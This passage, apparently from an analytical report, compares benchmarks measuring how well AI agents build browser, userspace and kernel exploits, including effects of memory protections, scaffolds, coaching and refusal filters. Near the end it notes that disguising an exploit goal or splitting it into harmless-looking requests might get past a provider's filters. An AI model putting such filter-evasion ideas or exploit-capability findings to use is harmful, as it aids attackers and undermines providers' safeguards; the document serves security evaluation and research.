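|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | turn 63 | turn 139 | turn 206 |
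| GPT-5.5 | turn 62 | turn 155 | turn 181 |

For Mythos Preview, the two steps add similar numbers of turns, 76 and 67, but the first multiplies the turn count by 2.2 and the second by 1.5. A tenfold increase from turn 63 would have ended at turn 630, more than twice the turn limit.

The averages understate the difficulty. All 123 of Mythos Preview's runs reached Tier 5, but only 99 reached Tier 3 and 41 reached Tier 2. The runs that dropped out were probably on harder bugs, so comparing the same bugs across tiers might show a steeper increase. Lee and Brumley's description of the successful runs avoids this problem, and it doesn't show tenfold growth either. In those runs, Mythos Preview had its first primitives inside the sandbox within about 40 turns, could read and write there by turn 60, and reached code execution between turns 110 and 200.

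On the benchmark's website, Lee and Brumley make a similar claim about money. The cheapest result that triggered a bug cost $0.32 per run, the cheapest with a primitive inside the sandbox cost $5, and the cheapest sandbox escape cost $14. The cheapest code execution also cost $14, because it was the same GPT-5.5 result. The first increase is about 16-fold, but the later ones are well below tenfold. Because each price is the lowest from any model, the differences reflect providers' prices as well as the difficulty of each stage.

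### Too little reasoning or too few turns

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models lacked the reasoning needed to get past the sandbox, and that more turns would not have helped. Their best evidence is that failed runs ended with very different numbers of turns left. If the 300-turn limit had been the main obstacle, many runs should have been cut off there, but few were. Mythos Preview also built complete exploits on the same benchmark within the same limit.

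The paper also cites the tenfold growth in turns as support. Apart from the problem with the numbers, that growth would support the opposite conclusion at least as well. If each stage took ten times as many turns as the one before, running out of turns would be an obvious reason for models to fail.

A run that ends early is also hard to interpret, because the model may have given up. Lee and Brumley noticed in early experiments that some models quit before using all their turns, so they ran a second test with automatic prompts that told models to keep going and submit what they had. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but escaped it on one bug instead of two. So part of GPT-5.5's difficulty in building primitives came from quitting early or not submitting its work for grading, while escaping the sandbox remained just as hard.

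The main comparison also used no context management, so nothing summarised or trimmed the growing record of a long run. A model might therefore lose track of its earlier findings even if its reasoning was good enough. The amount of work in a turn also isn't fixed. Output length per turn varied about threefold between models, and models were instructed to make several tool calls at once where they could.

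Mythos Preview may have needed more than the 300 turns allowed for some of the three bugs on which it got outside the sandbox but never ran its own code. Runs that got outside did so for the first time at turn 206 on average, with a standard deviation of 67. A run one standard deviation slower than average would have got out at turn 273, with only 27 turns left to reach code execution.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Lee and Brumley draw. A capable enough model can finish in 300 turns, and raising the limit doesn't help a model that stops at turn 150. In May, it was still unknown whether a public model could have escaped the sandbox with better memory, more persistence and many more turns.

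### Best of three and reliability per run

Lee and Brumley chose best-of-three scoring to measure the most a model could do, and they report its consistency separately. The Claude models had five runs per bug, but the main results count only three, so these models had no extra chances.

Mythos Preview reached code execution in a median of two out of three runs on the 18 bugs it solved. This implies that between 28 and 44 of the 123 runs across all bugs succeeded, or 23% to 36%. Under best-of-three scoring, it solved 44% of bugs.

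The gap between success by bug and success by run was small at the lower stages and larger at the higher ones. Mythos Preview built a primitive inside the sandbox on 85% of bugs and in 80% of runs. It got outside the sandbox on 51% of bugs and in 33% of runs. Lee and Brumley found that, across all the models that reached Tier 3, about 60% to 80% of runs reached it on bugs where at least one run did.

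Anthropic tested its own models on 18 disclosed bugs. Mythos Preview triggered the bugs much more consistently than the other models did, and its lead was larger when the models had to turn the resulting crashes into working exploits.

More attempts raise the best-of score even if the model gets no better. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, credit Mythos Preview with 21 of 41 bugs by combining the main comparison with a test that used automatic prompts, for a total of up to six runs per bug. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* attributes all 21 to the prompted test and describes the automatic prompts as human hints. But the prompted test alone produced 16, two fewer than the main comparison.

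Someone developing an exploit in private can repeat the run and keep an exploit that works, so best-of-three is a reasonable guide to what they could obtain. The success rate per run determines how many attempts they would have to pay for. Neither number measures how often the finished exploit works. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt against a real target, and an exploit that fails half the time is much less useful in that situation.

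### An expert's reading of the transcripts

Seunghyun Lee, the benchmark's co-author, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the Mythos Preview transcripts one by one. The Decoder quotes him as saying the model works like a "fairly competent browser / JS engine security researcher".

Lee's most striking example is CVE-2023-6702, a bug that makes V8 confuse a four-byte hash value with an object on its heap. According to Cheng and colleagues, the publicly known exploits depended partly on chance, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost deterministically. Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

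The practical improvement may be smaller than that contrast suggests. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (2024), a conference talk, reported a success rate of nearly 100% for an earlier exploit of this bug. That exploit had been entered in v8CTF, a Google programme that pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 bug, including bugs that are already public. Mythos Preview's work therefore stands out for its method. The model did not produce it every time, since its three runs on this bug averaged 12 of the 16 capabilities.

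Two other cases need more caution. Brumley writes for Bugcrowd that Mythos Preview created the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 on x86-64, the processor design in most PCs, after the people who reported the bug had failed to do so. He also cites CVE-2024-0519, which has no public exploit, as evidence that the model did more than memorise. Lee similarly said that human researchers had failed to reproduce that bug for over a year.

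On Lee and Brumley's leaderboard, Mythos Preview got no further than the patched code on either bug in the main comparison. With automatic prompts, it got outside the sandbox on CVE-2024-7965 and built a primitive inside it on CVE-2024-0519. Neither result is code execution, though both are impressive if people had struggled with the same bugs. The stronger claims may rest on some of the extra runs left out of the main results.

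The transcripts also offer some evidence about whether the models relied on memorised knowledge of the bugs. All 41 bugs are public, and write-ups exist for many of them. Lee and Brumley instructed the models to ignore anything they thought they knew about a bug, but an instruction cannot remove that knowledge. In the more reliable runs, they saw models read the patch, identify the affected type or assumption, and build primitives from there. The models drew on general techniques from their training, as a human researcher would. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

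Lee is well qualified to judge this work, but he reviewed results from his own benchmark and knew which model had produced them. No human experts attempted the same bugs under the same conditions, so "fairly competent" is his impression rather than a measured comparison. Brumley similarly considers Mythos Preview comparable to a well-trained specialist but below the very best experts, particularly those with deep V8 experience. His company sells training environments to AI developers, so it benefits from the view that models can do a lot but still have more to learn.

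Michael Price, a vice-president at the security company VulnCheck, was more sceptical in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*. He said that models were improving but could not yet exploit vulnerabilities reliably at scale. He based this partly on a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, and he seems to have had a broader kind of attack in mind than ExploitBench tests.

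### What remains after code execution

Lee and Brumley leave out weaponisation, which means turning a working exploit into a usable attack. An attacker would need code that does something useful, ways to avoid security software, and a way to keep access to the machine after the exploit first succeeds.

The agents also had the exact version of V8 they were attacking, whereas a real attacker may not know which version a target runs. The contents of the target's memory may differ from those on the test machine, and either difference can break an exploit that worked in the benchmark. For these reasons, Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as the success rate of real attacks.

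It is also unclear how far the results extend to other software. V8 is unusually well defended, and Brumley wrote in the Bugcrowd article that public models could probably already write full exploits for less hardened programs. He also told Infosecurity Magazine that success against Chrome's engine did not necessarily mean the same results against a web application. Both statements could be true, since web applications often have different kinds of flaws, but ExploitBench does not test either one.

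## How much memory protections reduce success

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues tested how much memory protections reduce agents' success by giving them the same bugs with the protections off and then on. They first ran seven models on all 898 tasks without the protections, allowing one two-hour attempt per task. They then had each model retry the tasks it had solved, this time with the protections on.

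The protections depended on the target. Userspace programs gained stack canaries and ASLR, and were compiled so that ASLR also randomizes the main program's location in memory. V8 gained ASLR and its heap sandbox. Linux gained KASLR and a ban on user namespaces. User namespaces let an ordinary process act as administrator inside an isolated environment, so it can reach more of the kernel's code.

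Each cell in this table gives a model's successes without protections, then how many of those tasks it solved again with them.

| Model | Userspace (520 tasks) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
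| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 | 12 → 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 | 7 → 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 → 0 | 0% |
| Sum over models | 246 → 37 | 87 → 20 | 36 → 12 | 369 → 69 | 19% |

### Results with protections off

Two-thirds of the unprotected successes came from userspace programs, but so did most of the tasks. The three strongest models solved userspace and V8 tasks at about the same rate, although Wang and colleagues call V8 substantially harder. Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks in each domain, GPT-5.5 solved 14% in userspace and 15% in V8, and GPT-5.4 solved 7% and 8%. Of the other four, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 did worse on V8 and Opus 4.7 did slightly better, but they all solved too few tasks of either kind for the comparison to mean much.

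The kernel tasks were harder for every model. GPT-5.5 solved 11% of them and Mythos Preview solved 6%, while no other model solved more than one task. Mythos Preview ranked above GPT-5.5 overall, so the overall totals don't show that GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel.

Some of the failures were probably due more to the bugs than to the agents. In V8, the models did better on bugs that people reported than on bugs that Google's automatic fuzzing found. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs with a clear security impact, whereas fuzzers also find many shallow crashes.

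### What survived with protections on

With memory protections enabled, Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes, GPT-5.5 kept 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 kept three of 54. The other four models kept none of their combined 38 successes.

Most of the gap between the two leading models comes from V8. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 successes (45%), while GPT-5.5 kept three of 27 (11%). Outside V8, they kept 24% and 19% respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce with this many tasks. This fits the ExploitBench results, where Mythos Preview got past the heap sandbox on about half the bugs and GPT-5.5 on only two of 41.

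GPT-5.5's three surviving V8 exploits are still a little surprising, because it never reached code execution in ExploitBench's main comparison. In ExploitGym, it used a different scaffold, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, and started with an input that triggered the bug. Some of ExploitGym's V8 tasks also involve bugs in the sandbox's own boundary, so the agent may not have needed a separate flaw to escape the sandbox in those tasks.

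With memory protections enabled, the models together kept a third of their successes in the kernel, the largest share of any domain. That figure is based on only 36 successes, 22 of them from GPT-5.5, so it is weak evidence that protections reduce agents' success less in the kernel than in other domains.

Wang and colleagues write that agents still succeed on 37 userspace tasks, 20 V8 tasks and 12 kernel tasks with memory protections on. These counts are summed across models, so a task that two models solved counts twice, and the number of different tasks is between 50 and 69. Without protections, the overlaps reported in the paper imply that the seven models solved 190 different tasks. Between 26% and 36% of those were therefore solved again by at least one model with the protections on.

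### Why the drop is hard to interpret

Mythos Preview never attempted the other 741 tasks with protections on, so 45 is a lower bound on what it would have solved in a full second run. It could have solved some of the tasks it had failed without protections, because each model had only one attempt and might have found the right approach on a second.

The same randomness also affects the tasks that Wang and colleagues did rerun. An agent that solves a task once may fail on it next time even if nothing has changed, and every such failure in the rerun is counted as an effect of the protections. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's median result on the bugs it solved was two successes in three runs. If it had rerun its 157 ExploitGym successes with the protections still off and repeated 60% of them, it would have solved about 94. The 45 it solved with the protections on would then be 48% of that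 number, instead of 29% of 157. Wang and colleagues don't report such a control run, so the true figure is unknown.

A later benchmark shows that this effect can be large. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents compiled versions of programs from before and after a fix, with no source code, description or triggering input. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 exploited 20 of 100 tasks. The team then rebuilt those 20 programs with stack canaries, position-independent code and several other standard protections. GPT-5.6 exploited only two of them again, though it still triggered the bug in 15.

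The 90% drop, from 20 solved tasks to two, probably overstates the effect of the added protections, because GPT-5.6 often fails to repeat its own successes. Wijayadi and colleagues also ran it three times on each of 20 tasks without the added protections. The averages they report imply seven successes in those 60 runs, with two tasks solved twice and three solved once. For a randomly chosen success, the chance that another run of the same task also succeeded is 2/7, or 29%. At that rate, rerunning the 20 solved tasks without the added protections would have produced about six successes, so the drop due to the protections is closer to six to two.

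The 29% comes from only five tasks, so it is a rough guide at best. It probably doesn't apply to ExploitGym, where agents had the source code and an input that triggered the vulnerability, and may have been more consistent. Wijayadi and colleagues say their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protections, because it also reflects variation in the agent's search and failures in the service that delivered its exploits.

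Direct evidence shows that protections caused some of the failures. In one CyberBinGym task, GPT-5.6 had exploited a stack overflow in the original program. In the rebuilt program, the overflow overwrote the canary and the program stopped. The agent found no way to leak the canary's value, and reported that the program generated a new canary for each connection, so the agent couldn't guess the value piece by piece over several attempts.

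ExploitGym's totals also don't show which protection stopped the exploits. Wang and colleagues can switch each protection separately, but their published comparison has them either all off or all on. For a target with two protections, that leaves out the two cases where only one is on. An exploit that failed with both on might have failed with either one alone, or only with both. One V8 example suggests that the protections overlap. When the team restored them for the October 2025 bug that GPT-5.4 had exploited, ASLR stopped the model from working out addresses reliably and sandboxing blocked later steps, so removing just one would probably not have let the exploit succeed.

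The ban on user namespaces also makes the kernel results harder to interpret. It can make the vulnerable code unreachable, so the agent has nothing to exploit, while KASLR leaves the bug reachable but harder to exploit. The combined result does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

Finally, it is unknown how many tasks have a solution with protections off, and the number is probably smaller with them on, because some bugs may be exploitable only in an unprotected program. The 112 successes that Mythos Preview lost are therefore a mixture of exploits it failed to find, tasks that had no solution, and bad luck.

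### One bug under increasingly strict protection

Security researcher Sean Heelan avoided the problem of unexploitable bugs by studying a single bug in depth. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes his experiment, Anamnesis, which used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The bug was in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. It was a zero-day that Heelan's own Opus 4.5 agent had discovered, so the models could not have seen an exploit for it in training.

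Heelan set up six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals. Some assumed the attacker did not know the initial state of the heap, for example, and others banned fixed offsets from the exploit. The goals included starting a command shell, writing a file and connecting to a remote server. He gave each agent ten runs, apparently in every scenario, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

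GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits, and most scenarios took less than an hour.

The hardest scenario combined ASLR, non-executable memory, fine-grained control-flow integrity, a hardware shadow stack and a sandbox that prevented the program from starting a shell. Heelan also removed every QuickJS function that gave scripts access to files or the operating system. The agent had to write specified text to a specified file. GPT-5.2 succeeded in just over three hours using 50 million tokens, more than the limit for the other runs. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the real cost closer to $150.

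Heelan's protections were much stronger than ExploitGym's, and the models tested were older. Yet Opus 4.5 solved four of Heelan's scenarios, while its successor, Opus 4.6, kept none of its 15 ExploitGym successes when protections were turned on. Several differences between the two tests help explain this.

Heelan's results are weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds, because an agent that succeeds in only 10% of its runs has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. QuickJS is also an easy target by browser standards. Heelan estimates that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex.

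The bug itself probably mattered most. Both agents used it to gain read and write access to the whole process's memory, and ASLR offers little protection against that much control. Many of ExploitGym's bugs give much less control at the start. How much a protection reduces success therefore depends heavily on the bug, and no single percentage can describe it.

The agents used known weaknesses and gaps in how the protections work in practice, as human exploit developers usually do, but combined them into complete exploits in a new way. Heelan says they did not break any of the protections in a general way. He changed the goals and restrictions along with the protections, so his experiment does not show how much each protection added to the difficulty.

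### The stage where agents lose an address

If randomised addresses are a serious obstacle, agents should get stuck when they need to leak one. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested this on 28 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In each challenge, players attack a small, deliberately vulnerable program to obtain a secret. Because the organisers intend players to solve the challenges, an agent's failure is unlikely to mean that no exploit exists.

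The competitions took place between September 2025 and March 2026, after both models' training data ended. Each agent had up to three 60-minute attempts per challenge. Two specialists, each with more than five years of experience in this kind of exploitation, read the records of the failed runs and judged how far the agent had got. The table shows the number of challenges on which each agent reached each stage at least once.

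| Stage | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 | 16 |

Both agents failed most often between triggering the bug and leaking an address. Once they had leaked an address, they usually completed the exploit. Claude Code had leaked an address in only four of the 17 challenges it failed, and Codex in two of its 12 failures. In one typical mistake, the agent tried to take control of the program without first leaking an address. It could redirect execution but had no valid address to send it to.

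Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that ASLR and position-independent code remain effective barriers, but their results support this mainly for heap and kernel challenges. In the ten ordinary userspace challenges, Claude Code leaked an address in all nine where it had triggered the bug, and Codex did so in nine of ten. In the heap challenges, each agent triggered six bugs, but Claude Code leaked an address in only one and Codex in three. In the kernel challenges, both agents triggered all six bugs, but Claude Code leaked an address in three and Codex in four.

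Randomisation therefore seems to stop agents mainly when a leak is difficult to obtain for some other reason. In heap challenges, the reason was often that triggering the bug corrupted the records the program uses to manage its memory. Later steps then failed, and the agent kept repeating them without realising why. Fujiwara and colleagues did not vary the protections, so they can't show how many of these attempts would have succeeded if addresses had been fixed.

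The agents also solved more challenges when they had more time. When the team reran the unsolved challenges with a 120-minute limit, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23, or 82% of the set. Part of the gain may come from the second chance rather than the extra time, since only the failures were rerun. In a separate test on eight of the hardest challenges, the agents received the records of their own failed attempts, and their success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%.

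### Protected kernels in later tests

Some newer work leaves the protections on throughout. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on disclosed Linux bugs that also affect Android phones. The agent had to start from an ordinary app and gain full control of the system, with KASLR, control-flow integrity and Android's restrictions on apps in force. An automatic check then ran each finished exploit on a fresh virtual phone.

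GPT-5.6 Sol triggered 38 bugs and wrote working exploits for 17 of them, or 45%. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 had eight confirmed kernel successes with protections on, out of 193 tasks. These results aren't directly comparable because GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model, its successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time, and the 45% counts only bugs it had already triggered. Ten of the 17 exploited bugs had no earlier public exploit, so copying cannot easily explain the result.

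In this part of Shehada and Qian's test, the agent failed to trigger 114 of the 152 bugs. More than 60% of those failures were due to restrictions on what an ordinary app may do, and roughly another 20% were due to features that were switched off in the Android kernel. The agent therefore could not reach about 90 bugs, compared with 21 that it triggered but failed to exploit. This suggests that, at least on Android, limiting access to vulnerable code may prevent more attacks than making the code harder to exploit. ExploitGym's kernel results combine these two kinds of failure, so they can't confirm this.

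*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports less success on a hardened Linux kernel. An agent tried one published technique after another but couldn't tell in advance which would suit the kernel's memory allocator. A human expert explained how the allocator worked and which approach to take, and the resulting exploit won a place in Google's kernelCTF competition. The paper concludes that complex kernel bugs still require human expertise at critical steps. That conclusion is based on one difficult bug, and Shehada and Qian's 17 exploits show that it doesn't hold for kernel bugs in general. But their agent failed on three of the ten bugs that people had already exploited.

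### Most exploits fail, but stronger models lose fewer

In ExploitGym, 300 of the 369 successes disappeared when the protections were turned on, which can be taken as evidence that decades-old protections still work against AI agents. But the share that survived rises from zero for the weakest models to 29% for the strongest, which can also be taken as a sign that the protections are losing their effect.

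The first claim is well supported for single attempts with a two-hour limit. Run-to-run variation exaggerates the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it. GPT-5.4 fell from 54 successes to three, which could happen by chance only if its results were extraordinarily inconsistent. The claim is weaker when agents have many attempts or much more time, as Heelan's experiment and the capture-the-flag results show.

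The evidence for the second point is weaker than the table suggests. None of Opus 4.6's 15 successes survived, but its true survival rate could still be as high as about 18%, the same as GPT-5.5's. Stronger models may also be more consistent, which would help them repeat more of their successes in any rerun, with or without protections. And the clearest difference, between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, comes mostly from V8. Even so, chance doesn't readily explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and there is a good reason to expect such a trend.

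Protections add steps to an exploit, and an agent has to complete all of them. As a simplified example, suppose the protections add two steps and an agent has the same chance of completing each. An agent that keeps 6% of its successes under the protections would then have a 24% chance per step, one that keeps 18% would have a 42% chance, and one that keeps 29% would have a 54% chance. Raising the chance per step from 54% to 70% would raise the share kept from 29% to 49%.

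Protections widen the gap between models. Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 when protections were off and 15 times as many when they were on. A test on unprotected software therefore overstates the danger that weaker models pose to protected software and understates how far ahead the strongest models are.

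## How time, tools and refusals change the score

A model's score depends on the test conditions as well as the target's protections. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on none, one or two of the 41 bugs, depending on the software around the model and whether that software reminded it to keep working. Time limits, instructions and safety filters also affect scores, and the two main benchmarks handle most of them differently.

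### Two hours or 300 turns

ExploitGym stops an agent after two hours, and ExploitBench stops it after 300 turns. Lee and Brumley argue that a provider's speed can greatly distort a time limit, noting that the model with the most calls in ExploitGym made about eight times as many as the model with the fewest.

Most of that difference arose because Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early. It had the lowest average, 54 calls per task, and its runs lasted only 14 minutes on average. A limit of 300 turns would not have changed that. Calls per minute are a better measure of speed. In the results from Wang and colleagues, they range from 2.1 for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5, a 2.6-fold difference.

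At these rates, GPT-5.5 could make about 645 calls in two hours and Mythos Preview about 340, whereas ExploitBench gives both models 300 turns. Calls and turns are not exactly the same, but the time limit seems to favour GPT-5.5. This may partly explain why the two models are closer in ExploitGym, although it probably matters more that ExploitGym's main test leaves out the heap sandbox.

Individual run times can vary far more than the averages. GPT-5.5 got outside the V8 sandbox in only two runs of ExploitBench's main comparison. Lee and Brumley's reported mean and standard deviation imply that one run took about 47 minutes and the other about 14 and a half hours. Delays at the provider probably caused the gap, since the two runs needed roughly 150 and 210 turns. A two-hour limit would have counted only the faster run. It would also have cut off many of Mythos Preview's runs, because that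 model took two hours and five minutes on average to gain its first capability outside the sandbox.

Turn limits favour models that do more work in each turn, and they don't account for cost. The average run in the main comparison cost $0.77 for MiniMax M2.7 and $204 for Mythos Preview. A turn limit is better for comparing what models can do, while a time limit better reflects the situation of an attacker who needs an exploit quickly.

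### What four more hours added

The two-hour limit cut off GPT-5.5 on 36% of ExploitGym's tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview solved tasks fastest in the first hour but was still solving new ones well after the second hour, with no clear plateau.

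Opus 4.6 usually kept working long after the point at which it tended to succeed, but the extra work rarely helped. In the two-hour test, its successful runs averaged 18 minutes, while all its runs averaged 67 minutes. Quitting early therefore doesn't fully explain why it leveled off. The measured gap between the two models depends on the time limit, and a longer limit increases Mythos Preview's lead.

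The six-hour runs raised the number of tasks solved by at least one agent from 190 to 239. Mythos Preview must have solved most of the 49 additional tasks, since Opus 4.6 never solved many more than 15. Extra time may not explain the whole increase, because if the six-hour runs were separate from the two-hour ones, they also gave each model a second attempt.

Wang and colleagues left the other models out of this test because of its cost, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.5's score would also have kept rising. That is unfortunate, because GPT-5.5 ran out of time more often than Mythos Preview did.

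### Coaching and the developer's own tool

ExploitBench measures the effect of the scaffold directly. Its second test adds automatic coaching prompts to the plain scaffold used in the main comparison. The scaffold prompts the model to submit what it has after 50 turns without a submission, and to continue if it stops working early. When the model has used 75% of its turns, the scaffold shows it how many remain and prompts it to concentrate on the best result still within reach.

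A third test, run only on GPT-5.5, replaces the plain scaffold with OpenAI's Codex, which has its own prompts and manages the growing record of a long run. The paper reports these three tests. *Real exploitation is a ladder*, by Lee and Brumley on the benchmark's website, adds a fourth that combines Codex with coaching.

| GPT-5.5's setup | Bugs with at least a primitive inside the sandbox | Bugs where it got outside | Bugs with code execution | Average cost per run |
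|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Plain scaffold with coaching | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Codex with coaching | 32 | 10 | 2 | $25 |

Coaching and Codex each helped GPT-5.5 build primitives on more bugs, but neither alone got it outside the sandbox more often. Together they got it outside on ten bugs. The paper doesn't include the fourth row, and it calls the benefit of Codex "real but small" because Codex added one capability on one bug. The fourth row suggests the benefit can be much larger.

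A likely explanation is that coaching and Codex fix different weaknesses. Codex keeps long runs organized but tends to stop early, and coaching makes it continue. The rise in average cost from $10 to $25 fits this, since longer runs cost more. So some of GPT-5.5's apparent reasoning limits in the main comparison probably came from the plain scaffold. But Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 21 bugs with the same scaffold, so the scaffold doesn't explain most of its lead.

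The fourth test also explains why published counts of GPT-5.5's full exploits differ. The paper counts one, for the WebAssembly bug CVE-2024-2887, which GPT-5.5 exploited in Codex. The website counts two because GPT-5.5 also exploited CVE-2024-1939 when it had both Codex and coaching, and Bugcrowd repeats that number. The website also marks GPT-5.5 with the plain scaffold as having reached Tier 1, but this isn't a third full exploit, because GPT-5.5 redirected execution and never ran its own code.

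Cheng and colleagues also count two, and correctly add that GPT-5.5 managed this only with a proprietary scaffold. But ExploitBench has no results for Mythos Preview in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex, so it doesn't show how much Mythos Preview would gain from its own developer's tool.

### Models that coaching did not help

Coaching seemed to make Gemini 3.1 Pro much worse. It built a primitive inside the sandbox on eight bugs, down from 16, and reached the patched code on 29, down from 40. The second drop is suspicious because the model had the patch and had easily reached that code before. Lee and Brumley report that connection failures with Google's service, which ended runs early, roughly tripled in the coached test.

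Those failures probably explain much of the decline. Among the bugs where Gemini reached the patched code, it built a primitive on 40% without coaching and 28% with it, proportionally a much smaller drop than from 16 to eight. Even the 28% includes bugs on which some runs may have stopped halfway. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reminders confuse the model.

With coaching, Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 bugs, up from 21, but achieved code execution on 16, down from 18. The message at 75% of the turn limit might have led it to settle for a partial result, though a difference of two bugs could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 built primitives inside the sandbox on 12 bugs with or without coaching.

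ExploitGym measures each model together with its scaffold, rather than separating the two in this way. Wang and colleagues ran the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in their developers' own scaffolds, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in Claude Code. GLM-5.1 may have been at a disadvantage because Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models.

### Instructions and who ran the tests

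Accounts differ on whether ExploitGym used identical prompts for all models or gave Mythos Preview an extra file, and both could be partly right. Every model had the same main prompt, but Mythos Preview also had a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads as further instructions.

Wang and colleagues don't say what the file contained, and they report no run without it. In discussing the benchmark's limitations, they say that instructions tailored to a model might raise its success rate. Mythos Preview's lead of 157 successes to 120 may therefore be partly due to the file. Its lead on V8 is better supported, since ExploitBench gave every model the same prompt and found a larger gap.

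Wang and colleagues ran most models, including Opus 4.6, at their highest available reasoning setting, but they chose a lower one for Opus 4.7 because it so often stopped early. Opus 4.7 had seven successes and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had 15. The different settings make this comparison a poor guide to whether the newer model is worse at exploitation.

Lee and Brumley say on the ExploitBench website that they had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the tests on its own computers with the public benchmark software and sent them the records, which they audited, reproduced and checked by hand. These checks are a reasonable safeguard against a false claim of success. They are less able to reveal whether a company discarded disappointing runs, though there is no evidence that Anthropic did so.

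The paper and the website also describe the prompt differently. The prompt in the paper includes a general system message and states that each command's output is cut off at 2,000 characters. According to the website, there was no separate system message and the limit was 128 kilobytes. The paper and the website may describe different versions of the software. The difference in limits could matter because a debugger or a search through V8's source code can easily print more than 2,000 characters.

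### Refusals and giving up

A model can also fail because it declines the task. AI developers discourage harmful use mainly by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running filters that block suspicious requests or answers. Wang and colleagues used programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic turn off the filters for approved security researchers, and Lee and Brumley were also enrolled in both. The training remains in place, so the model can still refuse.

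Refusals were rare and hardly affected the scores. Wang and colleagues observed 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1 across the 898 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved about 6% of its tasks, so if it had attempted the 36 it refused and done equally well, it would have gained about two successes. GLM-5.1 would probably have gained none.

Giving up had a larger effect. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided that a bug was not exploitable and ended the run. Opus 4.7's runs averaged 14 minutes overall and 22 minutes when they succeeded, so it must have abandoned many tasks in less time than it usually needed to solve one.

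Some of these decisions were probably right, since not every bug in ExploitGym can be exploited. A security team would value a model that quickly recognised bugs that can't be exploited, but the score doesn't distinguish between correctly judging a bug harmless and failing to exploit a dangerous one.

It is also unclear how much persistence would have helped. ExploitBench's standard prompt already includes an instruction not to give up, and coaching repeats it whenever a model stops. With coaching, Opus 4.7 improved only slightly, getting outside the sandbox on one bug instead of none, while its average cost per run rose from $30 to $46.

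### What the public product allows

With OpenAI's default filters off, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of ExploitGym's tasks. Wang and colleagues then turned the filters back on and used the benchmark's ordinary prompt. The filters stopped the model before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it averaged 4.4 successful requests, which it used for exploring its environment, and made no progress towards an exploit.

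The same model therefore went from 120 successes to none. The 120 successes are an estimate of what GPT-5.5 can do for someone who has approved access or finds a way past the filters. The zero shows what an ordinary customer could get by asking openly. Saying that GPT-5.5 can write exploits is correct about the model but misleading about the product as OpenAI sold it in May 2026.

The zero doesn't show how well the filters would resist a determined attacker. The benchmark's prompt explicitly tells the agent to exploit a vulnerability, so the goal is easy to detect. Wang and colleagues did not report any attempt to disguise the goal or split the work into requests that look harmless. They tested only OpenAI's filters, so the result may not hold for other companies' filters. They also did not measure how often the filters block legitimate work, which is the main problem approved access is meant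 to solve.

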